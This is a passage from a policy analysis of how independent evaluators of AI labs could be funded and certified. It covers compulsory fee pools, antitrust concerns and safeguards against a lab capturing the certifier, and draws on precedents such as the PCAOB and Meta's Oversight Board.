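Kalkar and colleagues looked for examples to follow in other fields. A US law makes listed companies and brokers pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, and a company that refuses to pay faces legal action. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for an independent review and can choose the reviewer. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US government and vehicle makers, and separate committees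 oversee its research and review the results.

Two of the models depend more on goodwill. Clothing brands choose whether to join the International Accord, a factory safety agreement that they fund on a sliding scale. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta can't take that money back, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue.

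Of these, Kalkar and colleagues prefer compulsory fees. Their fund would have a committee assign evaluators and would pay them for finishing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. A lab could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the labs nor the original evaluator could block the repeats.

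This design would deal with fees and the hope of being rehired, but an assessor could still want a job at the lab. The fund would also need a legal right to access so that a lab couldn't shut out its assigned evaluator.

### Objections to a pool filled by labs

Critics could object that a pool only replaces one paying lab with several, which may all prefer less demanding tests. If six labs contributed equally to a voluntary fund, it would lose a sixth of its money if one left and would close if they all left together. The fund's managers would know this when they chose evaluators.

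A legal duty to pay mostly answers this objection, if the labs have no seats on the fund's board and a public body sets the fees in advance. Labs could still lobby that body for lower fees, but they would have to do so before knowing what next year's reports would contain. Government money would also help, because it could keep the fund running for a while if the labs challenged the fees in court.

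A pool might also break antitrust law. Labs could use a joint fund to hold down evaluators' pay or shut out an evaluator they all disliked, and they might learn about each other's unreleased models through it. Koivula and Tlaie reply that an independent non-profit should run the fund. That would limit what the labs learn about each other, but it addresses the antitrust concern less well if the labs have agreed to hire only through the fund. A statute requiring them to use the fund would be safer, because they would be following the law instead of a private agreement.

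### Who checks the certifier

The certifier can come under a lab's influence too. It will probably recruit from the same small field as the evaluators, and it may rely on fees that labs ultimately pay. A certifier with few powers and narrow rules could give labs a reputation for safety they haven't earned. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' practices much.

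One way to make capture harder is to divide the work between separate bodies. Kalkar and colleagues would bar the designating body from doing evaluations and have a separately governed administrator run the fund. But they would house the administrator inside the designating body, and the clearinghouse would both accredit auditors and assign them. A lab that gained influence over either organisation could affect which evaluators qualify and which get work. Two fully separate bodies would cost more but would be harder to capture.

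Political pressure is another risk. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US federal agencies less independent of politics, but it wants the government to oversee its clearinghouse. Kalkar and colleagues note that the certifier could instead be private, like ABET, the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. A private certifier would be safer from a change of government but would have weaker powers to demand documents. Congress could give it some of those powers, as it did for the board that oversees auditors.

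Whichever form it takes, the certifier should publish its reasons for each decision, and its staff should follow the same rules on shares, job talks and cooling-off periods that it applies to evaluators. A separate body could also back-check the certifier by reopening a random sample of its files each year, including refusals, and deciding them again from the same documents. That body should have no prospect of taking over the certifier's job. In Gujarat, the colleges that checked the auditors never competed with them for work at the same plants.
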